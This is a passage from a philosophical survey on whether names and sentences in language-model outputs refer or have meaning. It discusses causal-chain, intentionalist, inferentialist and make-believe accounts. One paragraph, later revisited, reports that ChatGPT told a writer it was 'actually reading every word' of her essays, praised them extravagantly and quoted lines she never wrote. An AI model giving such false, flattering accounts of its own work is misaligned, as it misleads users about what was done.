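Kripke's account covers the textbooks. The dispute is over whether training a network on them continues the chain or breaks it.

### Whether the chain continues

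Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that the history of use connecting a name to its bearer probably continues through a language model's output. They compare ants whose trail happens to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" with a friend, Luke, who sends the same words in a text message. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved this, so Luke's word "Peano" must refer to Peano. Luke need not have met Peano or know much about him, because the word refers through a history of use that leads back to the man.

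The text that goes into a language model also has such a history. As Bender and Koller say, it consists of forms, but people have used those forms to refer to things, whether or not the network has any access to those uses. Mandelkern and Linzen therefore think we should ask whether language models belong to our linguistic community, rather than what they know about Peano. They cautiously answer yes. The same reasoning applies to the octopus, since the islanders whose messages it intercepts have handled coconuts.

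This is a form of externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on things outside the speaker's mind. In *On the referential capacity of language models*, Baggio and Murphy raise as a challenge the case of a model trained only on photographs of ants' trails that happen to spell English sentences. They find it obvious that such a model would have no philosophical interest, however fluent it was. But an externalist can accept that its names refer to nothing. On this view, even if the model had exactly the same weights as one trained on Wikipedia, only the names in the Wikipedia model's outputs would refer.

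A more direct challenge is that a word's history may not be what makes it refer. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, argues that in general it is not, drawing on work about explanations of why one thing is so rather than another. For example, the order in which two runners finished explains why Ann got the medal rather than Ben, but not why there was a medal. Similarly, the history of "Peano" could explain why the name refers to Peano rather than Dedekind, if it refers to anyone, without explaining why it refers at all. That might depend on something else about speakers that a language model might lack.

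### Whether a name needs an intention

The obvious candidate for what is missing is the intention Kripke describes, to use the name as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether it is necessary, and Koch takes up the question. He assumes for the sake of argument that language models have no mental states, and he limits his claim to semantic reference, which is what a name stands for in the language rather than what a particular speaker has in mind. But even semantic reference seems to require this intention for a name to pass from one user to the next. Mallory, who regards chatbot outputs as make-believe, objects that no machine repeats a name intentionally, so nothing connects its use of the name to the chain of earlier uses.

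Koch replies that the intention matters less than it seems to, because people mostly use names automatically. Someone who says that Obama gave a speech does not first decide to use "Obama" as her friends do. So Koch thinks that once a speaker has learned a name, it is enough that she does not intend to use it differently. A system without intentions trivially meets this condition.

Learning a name also requires something that connects the learner's later uses with the uses she learned from. In people, an intention to use the name as others do can provide this connection. Koch argues that a language model's design provides it, because pre-training makes the network reproduce the patterns in which people use words. Kripke wanted to exclude the case of a man who hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to his pet aardvark, and a network that learns in this way will not make such a decision.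 Koch accepts that developers could build a system that departed from human usage, but they have not done so.

Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, objects that the weak condition is too weak. Suppose a woman has mentioned Obama several times in conversation but, when asked whom she meant, says she had no intention of referring to anyone. We would then doubt that she had been referring to the former president. Yet she meets the condition, since she did not intend to use the name in some other way. Koch rejected the idea that speakers need an explicit intention each time they use a name, but Green replies that most intentions are implicit, like those with which people walk or eat. Green finds it more plausible that every use of a name requires at least an implicit intention to use it as others do.

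But the example may not show what Green needs it to show. Even if the woman was only testing a microphone and wasn't referring to anyone, the "Obama" she uttered was still the former president's name, and Koch's claim is about the name. Green holds that words keep their linguistic meaning when nobody means anything by them. He also agrees that generated names refer, though he argues for this from the models' sensitivity to grammar.

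Green's other, more serious objection is to Koch's claim that language models apply words "in just the same way" as the texts they learned from. Green replies that people use words to describe a red ball in front of them or to apologise, and a model without perception cannot describe the ball as they do. Koch could weaken this to "largely the same way". He arguably needs even less for names, since it might be enough that a model's uses of "Peano" depend in the right way on people's uses of it for Peano.

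But people often use one name for several bearers. Training text contains "Aristotle" as a name for the philosopher and for the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis. Green says the name is then ambiguous in the outputs too. An output that goes on to discuss the doctrine of the four causes is about the philosopher, and one that goes on to discuss Jackie Onassis is about the magnate. Sometimes there may be no fact of the matter about which bearer the name refers to. This is harmless when a text is merely vague, but chatbots can also mix people up. Suppose a generated biography of "Ann Smith" combines one woman's degree with another's prison sentence. It contains a serious falsehood about the first woman if the name refers to her, but not if it refers to the second. The history of the name cannot settle which woman it refers to, because both are part of that history.

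### Design instead of a chain

In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, Wheeler denies that any chain of communication reaches the output. He argues that training texts give a model only data about which words tend to follow which. He compares this to counting how often "and" occurs in his philosophy books, where it makes no difference to the count that Kant and A. J. Ayer wrote their sentences to express propositions.

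Wheeler thinks generated names can refer. His bank sends messages for "Samuel" to an e-mail account that he shares with his son, who is also named Samuel. Each message is for one of them in particular, although nobody at the bank is thinking of either. He explains this by a standing intention that the bank and its customers share. For ChatGPT, as for his thermostat, he appeals to the designers. They succeeded in building something that gives true answers, and he thinks this is enough for the names in those answers to refer.

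The comparison with counting seems wrong. Swapping all the names in the books around would not change the number of "and"s, but it would change a language model's outputs. Those outputs depend on which words people have written near "Peano", and people chose many of those words because of what Peano did. If he had taught in Bologna, more people would have written that he did, and models would be more likely to output it. Grindrod makes a related point when he asks what the probabilities themselves depend on. Wheeler also cites ChatGPT's statements about how it works. He recognises that it cannot introspect, but trusts the statements because its developers have published a good deal about its workings.

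Replacing the chain with design raises a further problem. Wheeler suggests that ChatGPT treats names roughly as Searle thought people do, as standing for whoever fits a body of descriptions. If this determined what the names refer to, Kripke's problem would return. If the training texts were mostly wrong about someone, that person's name would refer to whoever the errors fit. The designers' intentions might prevent this, but those intentions would need some link to the right person. At the bank, the link is a form that Wheeler filled in himself. For Peano, the only comparable link seems to run through the training texts, which brings back the chain.

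### Using a name and keeping it in use

*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* allows language models a limited role in naming. Grindrod draws on the British philosopher Gareth Evans, who held that each name has a naming practice, a body of information that a community associates with the bearer and that may be partly false. Producers can recognise the bearer and add what they learn from dealing with him or her. Consumers only draw on the existing information. Peano's pupils were producers. Almost everyone who uses his name today is a consumer, but they still refer to him just as his pupils did.

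Grindrod argues that language models are consumers in naming practices. They have stored the information that belongs to these practices, since they can rephrase and expand on it when a user asks. Researchers have also had some success in getting models with only pre-training to sort names by type. For example, given the sentence "Barbara came to the UK to work in the NHS", the model has to label "Barbara" as a person, "UK" as a place and "NHS" as an organisation.

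But models cannot be producers, because they have no dealings with the people whose names they output. If Ann moves from Paris to Lyon, someone has to notice and write it down before a model's training can reflect it. A community made up only of consumers could keep using Ann's name, but it could not keep its information about her up to date. Grindrod thinks the sceptics are right to this extent, since models depend on people to maintain the connection between words and the world. He adds that consumers can sometimes change the practice around a name. An influential historian can do this with Aristotle's name by spreading a falsehood, and a sufficiently influential chatbot could do the same.

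Evans might not have accepted this application. He required a speaker to show an intention to take part in a particular naming practice, mainly so that something would settle which Aristotle she was talking about. Grindrod drops the requirement and suggests that what comes later in the conversation could settle who is meant. He also cites Emma Borg's point that people may need intentions to set up a linguistic convention without needing them each time they follow it.

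### Whether words refer at all

Baggio and Murphy reject externalism itself, but they allow that Mandelkern and Linzen's argument is valid on its own terms for names and a few other expressions. The argument does not extend to most words. The history of "democracy", for example, does not lead back to an object that somebody once pointed at. "Here" and "us" depend on the speaker's location and group, so it is unclear what they would refer to in a chatbot's output. These examples limit the argument's scope but do not undermine it for "Peano".

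They then deny that externalism is right even about people. On the internalist view they share with Noam Chomsky, words are something like instructions to the mind's systems for thinking and planning. People use words to refer to things, but the words themselves do not refer. The ants' trail and Luke's message give a reader's language faculty the same data, but she treats them differently because she suspects that Luke had something in mind.

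One of Baggio and Murphy's arguments concerns two men, John and James, who are chasing each other. It may be true that John chased James athletically but not skilfully, and that James chased John skilfully but not athletically. No single event could be both skilful and unskilful, so Baggio and Murphy conclude that the oddity comes from how people think rather than from the external world. An externalist could reply that there were two chases, John's and James's. Even if the argument succeeds for events, it is not obvious that it has any bearing on Peano.

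If they are right, "Peano" does not refer in a chatbot's output, but neither does it refer in an encyclopedia. Luke would still differ from a chatbot in having a mind with which he can refer to Peano. Baggio and Murphy do want to allow that a generated biography of Peano has something to do with him, since otherwise nobody could call its errors false. They suggest that a generated summary can be *about* electrons without referring to them, because it has the same subject matter as if a person had written it. On this view, the output does not refer to an object but is still directed at one, so they too can say what thing the output is about.

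### Names that a model invents

People used "Peano" long before any language model did, but a model can also make up a new name. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald raise such names as a problem for bibliotechnism, their term for the view that language models, like libraries and printing presses, pass on what people have written and have no beliefs, desires or intentions of their own. The view develops an idea of the psychologist Alison Gopnik.

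On this view, any meaning in a model's output must be derived. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", her inscription has what Lederman and Mahowald call basic reference. The name in a printed copy has derived reference, because it is causally connected to what she wrote. So does the name in a photocopy, even if the page blew into a faulty machine and nobody meant to copy it. A photocopier responds only to ink, yet it reproduces words with their reference. Baggio and Murphy object that language models work with tokens such as "lessness", which are not words with histories. The photocopier example suggests that the size of the pieces doesn't matter if the process as a whole reliably reproduces words.

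Language models also produce sentences that nobody has written before. To explain how these could have derived meaning, Lederman and Mahowald describe a simple program that replaces the names in a sentence with other names from its data. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might output "Plato was born in 1564". This sentence is false but meaningful, and it takes its name from one text and its grammatical structure from another.

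A sentence can be grammatical and still be nonsense, such as "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail." But people can understand most of the sentences in a language model's training text and most of its outputs. The same network trained on gibberish would output gibberish. Lederman and Mahowald take this as evidence that the outputs inherit from the training text both the reference of individual words and whatever combines them into something a reader can understand.

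An invented name has no earlier uses to inherit its reference from. Lederman and Mahowald had GPT-4 choose a historical figure, make up a new name for that person and relate some facts. The output described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, grew increasingly paranoid, had a part in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. They think the name plausibly refers to Robespierre, although nobody had used it for him before. In their second example, the objects are new too: a model makes a picture out of typed characters, names its parts and describes it using those names. Something similar happens whenever a coding agent names a function it has just written and later mentions it by that name.

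Kripke's theory requires anyone who introduces a name to intend it for a particular thing. If models have no intentions, a bibliotechnist has to find the intention elsewhere. Lederman and Mahowald consider four groups of people who might supply it:

- People who rated the model's responses during training may have tied its words to human goals. But models without this stage of training also produce text that seems meaningful.
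- Developers may have had a general intention that covers new names, just as the makers of a thermometer intend its numbers to stand for temperatures that nobody has thought of. But suppose one team builds a model as a chatbot and another builds the same model to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if names referred only in the chatbot's outputs. This also counts against Wheeler's account.
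- The user may intend the new name to stand for whoever the output describes best. But if a program that picked words at random happened to produce the same prompt, Lederman and Mahowald think that "Marion Starlight" would still refer to Robespierre.
- Readers may give the name its reference, as Cappelen and Dever hold in *Making AI Intelligible*. Lederman and Mahowald find this reply the most promising. But imagine a frog that has evolved to croak only on nights before rain, with a croak that sounds like "rain". People could learn about the weather from it, though it is not speaking English.

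These objections depend on intuitions about strange cases, and the intuition about the random prompt is not very firm. Much of the output's story about Marion Starlight also fits Louis Antoine de Saint-Just, who sat on the same committee as Robespierre and was guillotined on the same day. If a person had told the story, we could ask her whom she meant. A user could ask the chatbot too, and it might well output "Robespierre", but a sceptic will regard that as just another likely continuation. If nobody meant anyone, it is hard to see why the name should refer to one of these men rather than the other.

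Perhaps a bibliotechnist could explain how a generated name refers by appealing to the description that introduces it, without attributing an intention to the model. Kripke allowed people to introduce names by description, and Koch thinks language models could do so too. The words in the description are already in use and have derived reference. English also has conventions for introducing names, as in "Call the tower on the left A". If following a convention takes no intention, a model that outputs this sentence may give "A" a referent simply by following one. This would work for a picture with only one tower on the left, but not for "Marion Starlight" if the description fits two people.

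Lederman and Mahowald also have some sympathy with bibliotechnists who say that invented names are meaningless but the rest of the output is meaningful. But they give more space to interpretationism, which Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson defended in different forms. On this view, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. A good explanation lets people easily derive accurate predictions about a wide range of situations. We learn nothing new about an apple by supposing that it wants to fall. But suppose a user tells a chatbot that Lu is a professor of French history and asks for some facts about Lu. If we assume that the model believes Lu is a professor of French history, we can quickly predict that it will output that Lu teaches, holds office hours and reads French, which nobody could easily work out from the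 network's weights.

If interpretationism is true and models meet its standard, they can have intentions without being conscious, and they can introduce names as people do. The directedness of "Marion Starlight" would then belong to the system. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that invented names provide some evidence that language models have intentions. But someone who is more confident that models lack intentions than that "Marion Starlight" refers to anybody can conclude instead that the name is empty. The case that a familiar name like "Peano" refers is stronger, because the name has a long history of human use regardless of whether models have minds.

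### What a name does not settle

Suppose, then, that every name in a chatbot's outputs refers to its bearer, leaving aside the names of people who never existed. This does not explain even how an answer that consists only of a name can be wrong. If a user asks who proved that arithmetic is incomplete and the chatbot outputs "Peano", the answer is wrong because the name refers, as it should, to Peano, who did not prove this. Only the question and the name together make up something that can be false, as with "Paris" in answer to a question about the capital of France.

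Lederman and Mahowald hold that a name in a model's output can refer even when the sentence containing it is meaningless. Their example is a unigram model, which picks words at random from its training text, regardless of the words already picked. Each word is a copy, as in a photocopier, so the name "Shakespeare" in the output refers to Shakespeare. Most of the output is gibberish. Very occasionally the model will produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", but they hold that even this string is meaningless, because the words came together by accident, like sand blown into the shape of a sentence.

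The argument from the history of a name does not depend on how the words around it were chosen. It applies equally to a chatbot, which does not put words together by accident, and to a unigram model, which picks each word independently of the others. The argument can show that the output "Peano taught in Turin" contains a name for Peano, but not that the output says where he taught.

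## "Paris is the capital of France": whether a generated sentence states anything

A user asks a chatbot what the capital of France is, and the chatbot outputs "Paris is the capital of France." Suppose that "Paris" and "France" refer to the city and the country. The two names would also refer to them in a list, which would state nothing, so if the output states something, that is presumably because it is an English sentence.

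*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* treats a proposition as a set of possible worlds, or ways things could be. The proposition that Paris is the capital of France is the set of worlds in which Paris is the capital of France, and it is true if the actual world is one of them. For a generated string to state this proposition, something must connect the string with this set of worlds rather than with another set or with none. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that nothing makes this connection.

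### The argument that generated sentences mean nothing

Their argument has two premises:

1. An expression has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has the right kind of intentions.
2. Language models do not have intentions of that kind.

If both are true, the outputs of language models have no literal meaning. This conclusion goes further than the claim, which many philosophers would accept, that a chatbot means nothing *by* its sentences.

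The main argument that meaning needs intentions relies on ambiguity. "A bat is stuck in the window" can express the proposition that a flying mammal is stuck there or that a piece of sports equipment is. If the window contains a cricket bat and no animal, only the second proposition is true. Suppose Sita mistakes the cricket bat for an animal and says the sentence. Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they take her to be talking about sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what Sita said is false. If so, what she said does not depend on how her hearers interpret it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that it depends at least partly on her intention.

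They add that if Sita is sure the thing is one kind of bat or the other but cannot tell which, it would be very odd for her to say that a bat is stuck in the window. They also say that if she has only overheard the sentence, she can report "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window" without knowing what she is reporting, because the first speaker's intention determines what that is.

"Paris is the capital of France" is not ambiguous in this way, unless "Paris" could refer to the town in Texas. Hattiangadi and Schoubye therefore offer a more general argument. Marks and sounds mean nothing in themselves, and infinitely many possible languages could give the same marks different meanings. Even within English, "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada but may be about a car in Britain. They hold that a speaker's intention determines which conventions apply, within limits.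 Sita cannot use "boot" to mean part of a car when talking to Canadians in Toronto, because she has no reason to expect them to understand her.

Few people think about conventions when they speak, so these intentions have to be implicit. On their account, Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment. Each concept corresponds to an English word, and this correspondence is her implicit belief about what the words mean. She implicitly intends to talk about an animal if a thought containing the animal concept leads her to say "bat".

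The bat example does not by itself establish the general conclusion. If nothing selects one of the two meanings of "bat", the sentence has no single meaning, but it could still have some meaning. For instance, it is false on both interpretations when the window is empty. To conclude that the sentence has no meaning at all, the argument needs the claim about infinitely many possible languages. But the people who wrote the training text were writing in English, and a defender of generated meaning can say that this history selects English over the other languages.

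### What language models are said to lack

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models don't have even implicit intentions. A program cuts the training text into tokens by how often sequences of characters occur, not by what they mean. The letters "bat" get the same numerical code whether the writer meant an animal or a piece of equipment. Networks of the same design can process images or brain scans, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye think nothing in a network indicates that its numbers stand for language. If a network had implicit beliefs, they would be about which tokens tend to occur together.

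They contrast this with someone asking Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University. She understands the question, remembers that the F train stops nearby, and answers because she believes this. A model has no memories of Jackson Heights to consult. The program also picks tokens partly at random, so it may give inconsistent answers to the same question. When Sita chooses between wordings, they all express the same belief.

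The point about "bat" holds only for the input, because the network's layers then adjust each token's numbers to the words around it. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* gives the example of "racket", which can mean a piece of sports equipment or a loud noise. Training pushes the numbers for some occurrences of "racket" towards making words like "tennis" and "serve" more probable nearby, and the numbers for others towards favouring "din" and "banging". The trained network then has different states for the two words. These states are rather like Sita's two concepts, but it would take more argument to show that either is about equipment or noise rather than about neighbouring words.

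The comparison with brain scans is also weak, because it concerns a network's design before training, not what the network has learned. But the claim that chatbots lack communicative intentions may well be true for other reasons. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* accepts it, mainly because developers train chatbots to maximise a score based on which responses people prefer. Nothing guarantees that conveying any particular proposition will consistently raise that score.

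### Deference and conceptual role

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the natural reply that a chatbot borrows the meanings of its words from the people who wrote its training text, as Mandelkern and Linzen argued for names. They follow Kripke in requiring the borrower to defer to earlier users. A woman who learns the name "Peano" from a web page defers implicitly, because reading the page gives her a concept of Peano that explains how she later uses the name. They think a model acquires no such concept. They add that a general intention to speak as the community does would not settle what "bat" means, since the community uses the word in both senses.

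*Making AI Intelligible* drops the requirement to defer and proposes that a system can denote whatever was the main causal source of the information it received in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that if the main source for the name "Muhammad" was a famous boxer, a chatbot that tells a customer also named Muhammad his credit score will be referring to the boxer. This is a problem for a theory that gives every occurrence of a name the same source. But the customer's name presumably reached the chatbot from his own records, and a better theory could count those as the source.

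Another reply is that a word gets its meaning from its role in reasoning. The word "and" is the best example. Anyone who understands it can infer "A and B" from the premises A and B, and can infer either premise from "A and B". If a model's outputs follow these rules, perhaps its "and" means what ours does. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that an electronic component called an AND gate follows the same pattern. It outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, and the 1 may stand for "on", "bright" or "high voltage". The pattern amounts to conjunction only if A and B are propositions, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye have already argued that a model's outputs express no propositions.

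This is a good answer to anyone who hopes to get meaning from structure alone. It is weaker against someone who thinks "Paris is the capital of France" gets its meaning from English, because she already has a proposition to put in place of A.

### Meaningful words without a speaker who means them

Green argues that generated sentences do have their English meanings. He starts from distinctions that the British philosopher J. L. Austin drew between things people do when they speak. His example is the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka", which means that the dog barks:

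| Act | What the speaker does | How someone else could report it |
|---|---|---|
| Phatic | Utters the words in a way that is sensitive to their grammar | Mitch said, "Mbwa anabweka." |
| Locutionary | Utters them knowing what they mean | Mitch said that the dog barks. |
| Illocutionary | Also commits himself to what they state | Mitch claimed that the dog barks. |

A speaker can perform a phatic act without understanding the sentence. He only needs to be sensitive to the fact that "mbwa" is a noun and "anabweka" a verb, for example by accepting that the sentence would still be grammatical if another verb replaced "anabweka". His word "mbwa" still refers to dogs, and he may say something true without knowing what he has said. An actor speaking his lines usually performs locutionary acts but not illocutionary ones.

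If dust happens to settle on the floor in the shape of "Mbwa anabweka", no phatic act has taken place. Green holds that there are not even any words on the floor, because grammar had no effect on where the dust fell. Since grammar does affect what a language model outputs, he concludes that models perform at least phatic acts, so their words are real words with their usual linguistic meanings. He takes no position on whether models can also perform locutionary or illocutionary acts.

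Sensitivity to grammar cannot by itself settle which language a chatbot's output belongs to. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that the writers of the training text had spoken a different language, with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If the text had the same statistics, training would produce the same weights. But sensitivity to grammar doesn't settle the question for someone reciting Swahili either. His sentence is Swahili presumably because he got it from Swahili speakers, and a chatbot's sentence also comes from speakers of a language, English, though less directly.

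Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the person reciting at least intends to speak Swahili. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* denies that meaning requires communicative intentions, even when the speaker is human. Suppose a quiz contestant means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "rats" by a slip of the tongue. She has said something false and will lose the point, although she never intended to use the word "rats".

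The paper explains such slips using psychological models of how people produce words. The concept of a dog activates the word "dog" in a speaker's mental vocabulary, but it also activates related words, such as "cat" and "bone". The speaker produces the most active word, which is occasionally the wrong one. On this account, the word she produces carries its conventional meaning, whatever she had in mind.

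This suggests another explanation of Sita's remark about the bat. She intended to talk about an animal, but her mental vocabulary also supplied the word for the animal, so we can't tell from her case whether the intention or the selection of the word determined what her remark meant. In a slip of the tongue, the speaker selects a word that doesn't match her intention, and her remark takes its meaning from the selected word.

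However, the contestant was trying to speak English, so her slip shows only that speakers need not intend every word they produce. To argue that a system without any intentions could also produce words, the paper compares chatbots with chess programs. A chess program does not intend to follow the rules of chess, but people designed it to conform to them, so we can treat its outputs as moves. It is hard to deny that a program can put its opponent in check, even if a sceptic insists that only players make moves.

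The paper calls meaning a low bar, and its main example of a chatbot that clears it is unflattering. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg gave ChatGPT links to her essays and asked it to help her choose which to send to a literary agent. It praised them extravagantly. When she asked whether it was really reading them, it output "I am actually reading them—every word", along with quotations she had never written. It had not retrieved the essays. The obvious criticism is that ChatGPT's sentence was false, and a meaningless string can't be false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can say only that it was false on the interpretation readers gave it.

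### Whether context can settle an ambiguity

Even if generated words have their usual meanings, something has to determine which meaning applies when a word has several. Hattiangadi and Schoubye consider a chatbot that receives the question "Are there any mammals that can fly?" and outputs "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly." They hold that there is no fact of the matter about what "bat" means in this answer. Readers take it to mean the animal because the answer would otherwise be irrelevant and obviously false.

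But if "bat" works as "racket" does, the question about mammals also affects the network's state, and a question about cricket would affect it differently. The state affects which words are likely next, making "wings" more likely than "willow". According to *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, this difference would make the output a use of the word for the animal. The meaning would then depend neither on an intention nor on what a reader finds helpful.

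The user's intentions can also help. Someone who says that a five-year-old boy of 130 centimetres is "quite tall" is right if she is comparing him with other five-year-olds, but not if she is comparing him with people in general. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that the speaker's intention normally settles the comparison, and that a chatbot's "tall" is therefore indeterminate. In passing, they make an exception for outputs whose interpretation depends on a user's prompt. This exception may be large, since most chatbot outputs are responses to prompts. A user who asks whether the boy is tall for his age has already chosen the comparison.

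Pronouns are more difficult. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses and either could own them. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* argues that the rules of English determine more about such cases than philosophers have supposed. For example, in "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" refers to Phil if Liz poked someone because of what Phil did, and to Stanley if the speaker is comparing what Phil and Liz each did.

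These rules can apparently override a speaker's intention. People find it odd to say "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her". According to the paper, the parallel between the two clauses makes "her" refer to Reagan, who is the wrong sex for the pronoun. The sentence still seems odd even if the speaker explains that she meant Thatcher.

However, the rules determine who "him" refers to only once it is clear how the clauses are connected, and the words about Phil, Stanley and Liz allow both connections. A network's state or the earlier conversation may favour one connection. If neither does, a generated sentence may have no single truth condition. Green accepts that some outputs have this problem, and expects people to provide context that models cannot. "The metal is not warm enough" might be about keeping a plate of food warm or about working iron,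 and the people in the conversation usually know which.

The sentence about Paris depends very little on its context. The user's question rules out the town in Texas, and a date settles which time the present tense refers to. If intentions were needed only to choose between meanings, they would hardly be needed here.

### Readers who supply the meaning

People learn a lot from generated sentences, which is puzzling if those sentences mean nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think readers pretend that the sentences mean something. If an ant's trail in the sand happened to look like "A bat is stuck in the window", someone who saw it would automatically read it as if a competent English speaker had written it, though she would agree that it really means nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call what she attributes to it "ersatz meaning". They say readers treat chatbots' outputs the same way and choose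 the interpretations most likely to give them knowledge.

This explains how readers choose interpretations, but not why the chosen interpretations are so often true. An ant's trail that looked like "Paris is the capital of France" would not be evidence about France. A chatbot's output is evidence because its training text came from people who knew the capital.

Lederman and Mahowald base their comparison between language models and photocopiers on the same history. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful, because copying preserves what Carson wrote. They deny that language models are sensitive to meaning, arguing that training would produce the same weights if the text had the same statistics but belonged to the language with different meanings. But a photocopier would also produce the same marks if Carson had written in that language.

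The statistics probably could not stay the same either, since what people write about "Paris" depends on which city has that name. A better reason to doubt the comparison with photocopiers is that models compose new sentences. But many people have already written that Paris is the capital of France, so the comparison fits this sentence about as well as it could fit any.

Mallory also thinks that readers pretend, and explains how using the American philosopher Kendall Walton's theory of make-believe. In a game of make-believe, a prop is an object that makes it appropriate to imagine something, whatever its maker intended. An actor can use a banana as the dagger that stabs Caesar, although the farmer did not grow it for that purpose. Some games teach people about the real world, such as imagining Italy as a boot and looking at the arch to learn where the town of Crotone is. Mallory thinks a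 chatbot's strings are props in games of this kind. A user imagines that a character has answered her question, and learns something about the real world from the imagined answer.

This lets Mallory deny that people who talk to chatbots are usually deluded. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist. His secretary knew it was a program, but after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum thought ELIZA could induce delusional thinking in normal people. Mallory replies that if the secretary had believed the program was a person, she would presumably have worried about switching it off at night, and that she was more like a theatregoer who cries when a character dies.

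Reports of what chatbots say are then also partly pretence. In Mallory's view, "Siri says that the film is on at 8pm" is literally false, since Siri says nothing. But listeners can ignore the pretence and still learn when the film is on.

Mallory extends the account to pocket calculators, which on this view produce only marks, though the marks reliably match correct arithmetic. The theory seems strained here, because someone who reads "4" on a calculator does not appear to be imagining anything. The mark is an ordinary numeral, and people designed the device to display it when the answer is four. If the display literally means four even though the calculator has no intentions, then a chatbot's lack of intentions is not a good reason to treat its sentences as mere props.

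*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* describes readers as interpreting outputs without any make-believe. It compares two ways to get from a question to a proposition. A person can consult texts and interpret them, or she can prompt a model and interpret its output. The people who wrote the texts had been to Paris, seen maps of France, or relied on others who had. The model relies on the connections these people made between words and the world, and makes none of its own. According to the paper, the model learns that people say "Paris is the capital of France" in certain contexts, but not that Paris is the capital of France.

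The paper connects this with disquotation, the step from calling the sentence "Snow is white" true to saying that snow is white. This step takes a speaker from talking about words to talking about snow. In the paper's view, people take this step but models do not, because models only recombine patterns from the words they were trained on.

The paper also defines success for an output. Let *H* be the set of propositions that an ideally well-informed person could draw from reliable texts about the user's question, and let *A* be the set that a reader draws from the chatbot's output. The output succeeds if every proposition in *A* is also in *H*. "Paris is the capital of France" succeeds, but an output that added that Lyon had been the capital until 1900 would fail. Because the definition compares the output with texts rather than with France itself, an output could succeed and still be false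 if the reliable texts were wrong.

The paper holds that human readers assign meaning to outputs, but readers can do this badly. A learner of English who thinks that "capital" means "oldest city" might read the chatbot's sentence and come to believe that Paris is the oldest city in France. He would seem to have misunderstood the sentence, just as if he had read it in a guidebook. Hattiangadi and Schoubye cannot say this, because they hold that taking "bat" to mean sports equipment in the answer about flying mammals would not strictly be a misunderstanding, only a bad choice for someone who wants to learn. Mallory could say that the learner has broken the rules of the game. But if those rules are just the rules of English, it is unclear what the game adds to the claim that the output is in English.

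So the reader interprets the sentence, but English determines whether her interpretation is correct. This is a reason to locate the sentence's directedness in the language rather than in the reader.

### The sentence, the output and the system

Someone who says that a chatbot's answer "says something" may have any of three conclusions in mind:

- The sentence has a truth condition.
- The output says that something is so.
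- The system says that something is so.

If the output is in English, the sentence has a truth condition. It is about Paris, it describes Paris as the capital of France, and it is false if Paris is not the capital. The same is true of the sentence in a grammar exercise, where nobody is informing anyone about France.

An output can contain a false sentence without being mistaken. If a user asks for an example of a false sentence and the chatbot outputs "Lyon is the capital of France", it has done what the user asked. The same sentence would be a mistake if the user had asked what the capital of France is. So an output says that something is so only if its sentence has the right role in the exchange as well as a truth condition.

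A generated sentence may be able to state something even if nobody means it. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, gives the example of a note reading "It's raining" that somebody scribbled absentmindedly, without intending to tell anyone. A passer-by can still reasonably treat it as information about the weather. Leighton distinguishes a sentence's role in reasoning from its answerability to the world. "The capital of France is Paris" supports the conclusion that Paris is in France and rules out the claim that Lyon is the capital. It is answerable to the world if people think they must withdraw it when the evidence is against it. People generally treat chatbots' answers to factual questions this way, though some philosophers think an answer needs more than this to be genuinely about the world.

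This does not make the system a speaker. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* describes three possible sources for the conversation with Guinzburg: a hidden intelligence with human intentions, a mindless program that stitches together retrieved passages, and an actual chatbot. The sentences would mean the same in each case, and "I am actually reading them" could be criticized by the same standard. But only the hidden intelligence would clearly have been lying or boasting.

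Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument best supports denying that the system says anything. If models lack the right intentions, they do not mean that Paris is the capital of France. To show that the sentence also has no truth condition, the argument needs the disputed claim that words need intentions behind them each time they are used. Leighton observes that people easily slide from saying that models lack communicative intentions to saying that their outputs are not about anything, partly because "intention" and "intentionality" sound similar.

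Saying that something is so also takes more than an intention. Leighton thinks that language models are sensitive to norms but not responsible to them. A chatbot will often output a correction when a user objects to an answer, and Leighton counts this as sensitivity. A speaker who is responsible to norms treats what she has said as a commitment, and other people can hold her to it.

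## A parrot that says "red": inference, commitment and statements

Suppose someone trains a parrot to squawk "That's red" reliably at red things. A person who says this in front of a postbox has described the postbox. Brandom (2018), in *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism*, denies that the parrot has described anything. The parrot doesn't know that red things are coloured, or that something red cannot be green all over, so the noise has no significance for it.

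Brandom, an American philosopher, takes the distinction between labelling and describing from his former colleague Sellars. If they are right, a reliable connection between words and things is not enough for a statement. A language model trained only on text has almost the opposite abilities to the parrot. It has never responded to a red thing, but if a user asks whether a red postbox is coloured, it will output "yes".

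### What a label lacks

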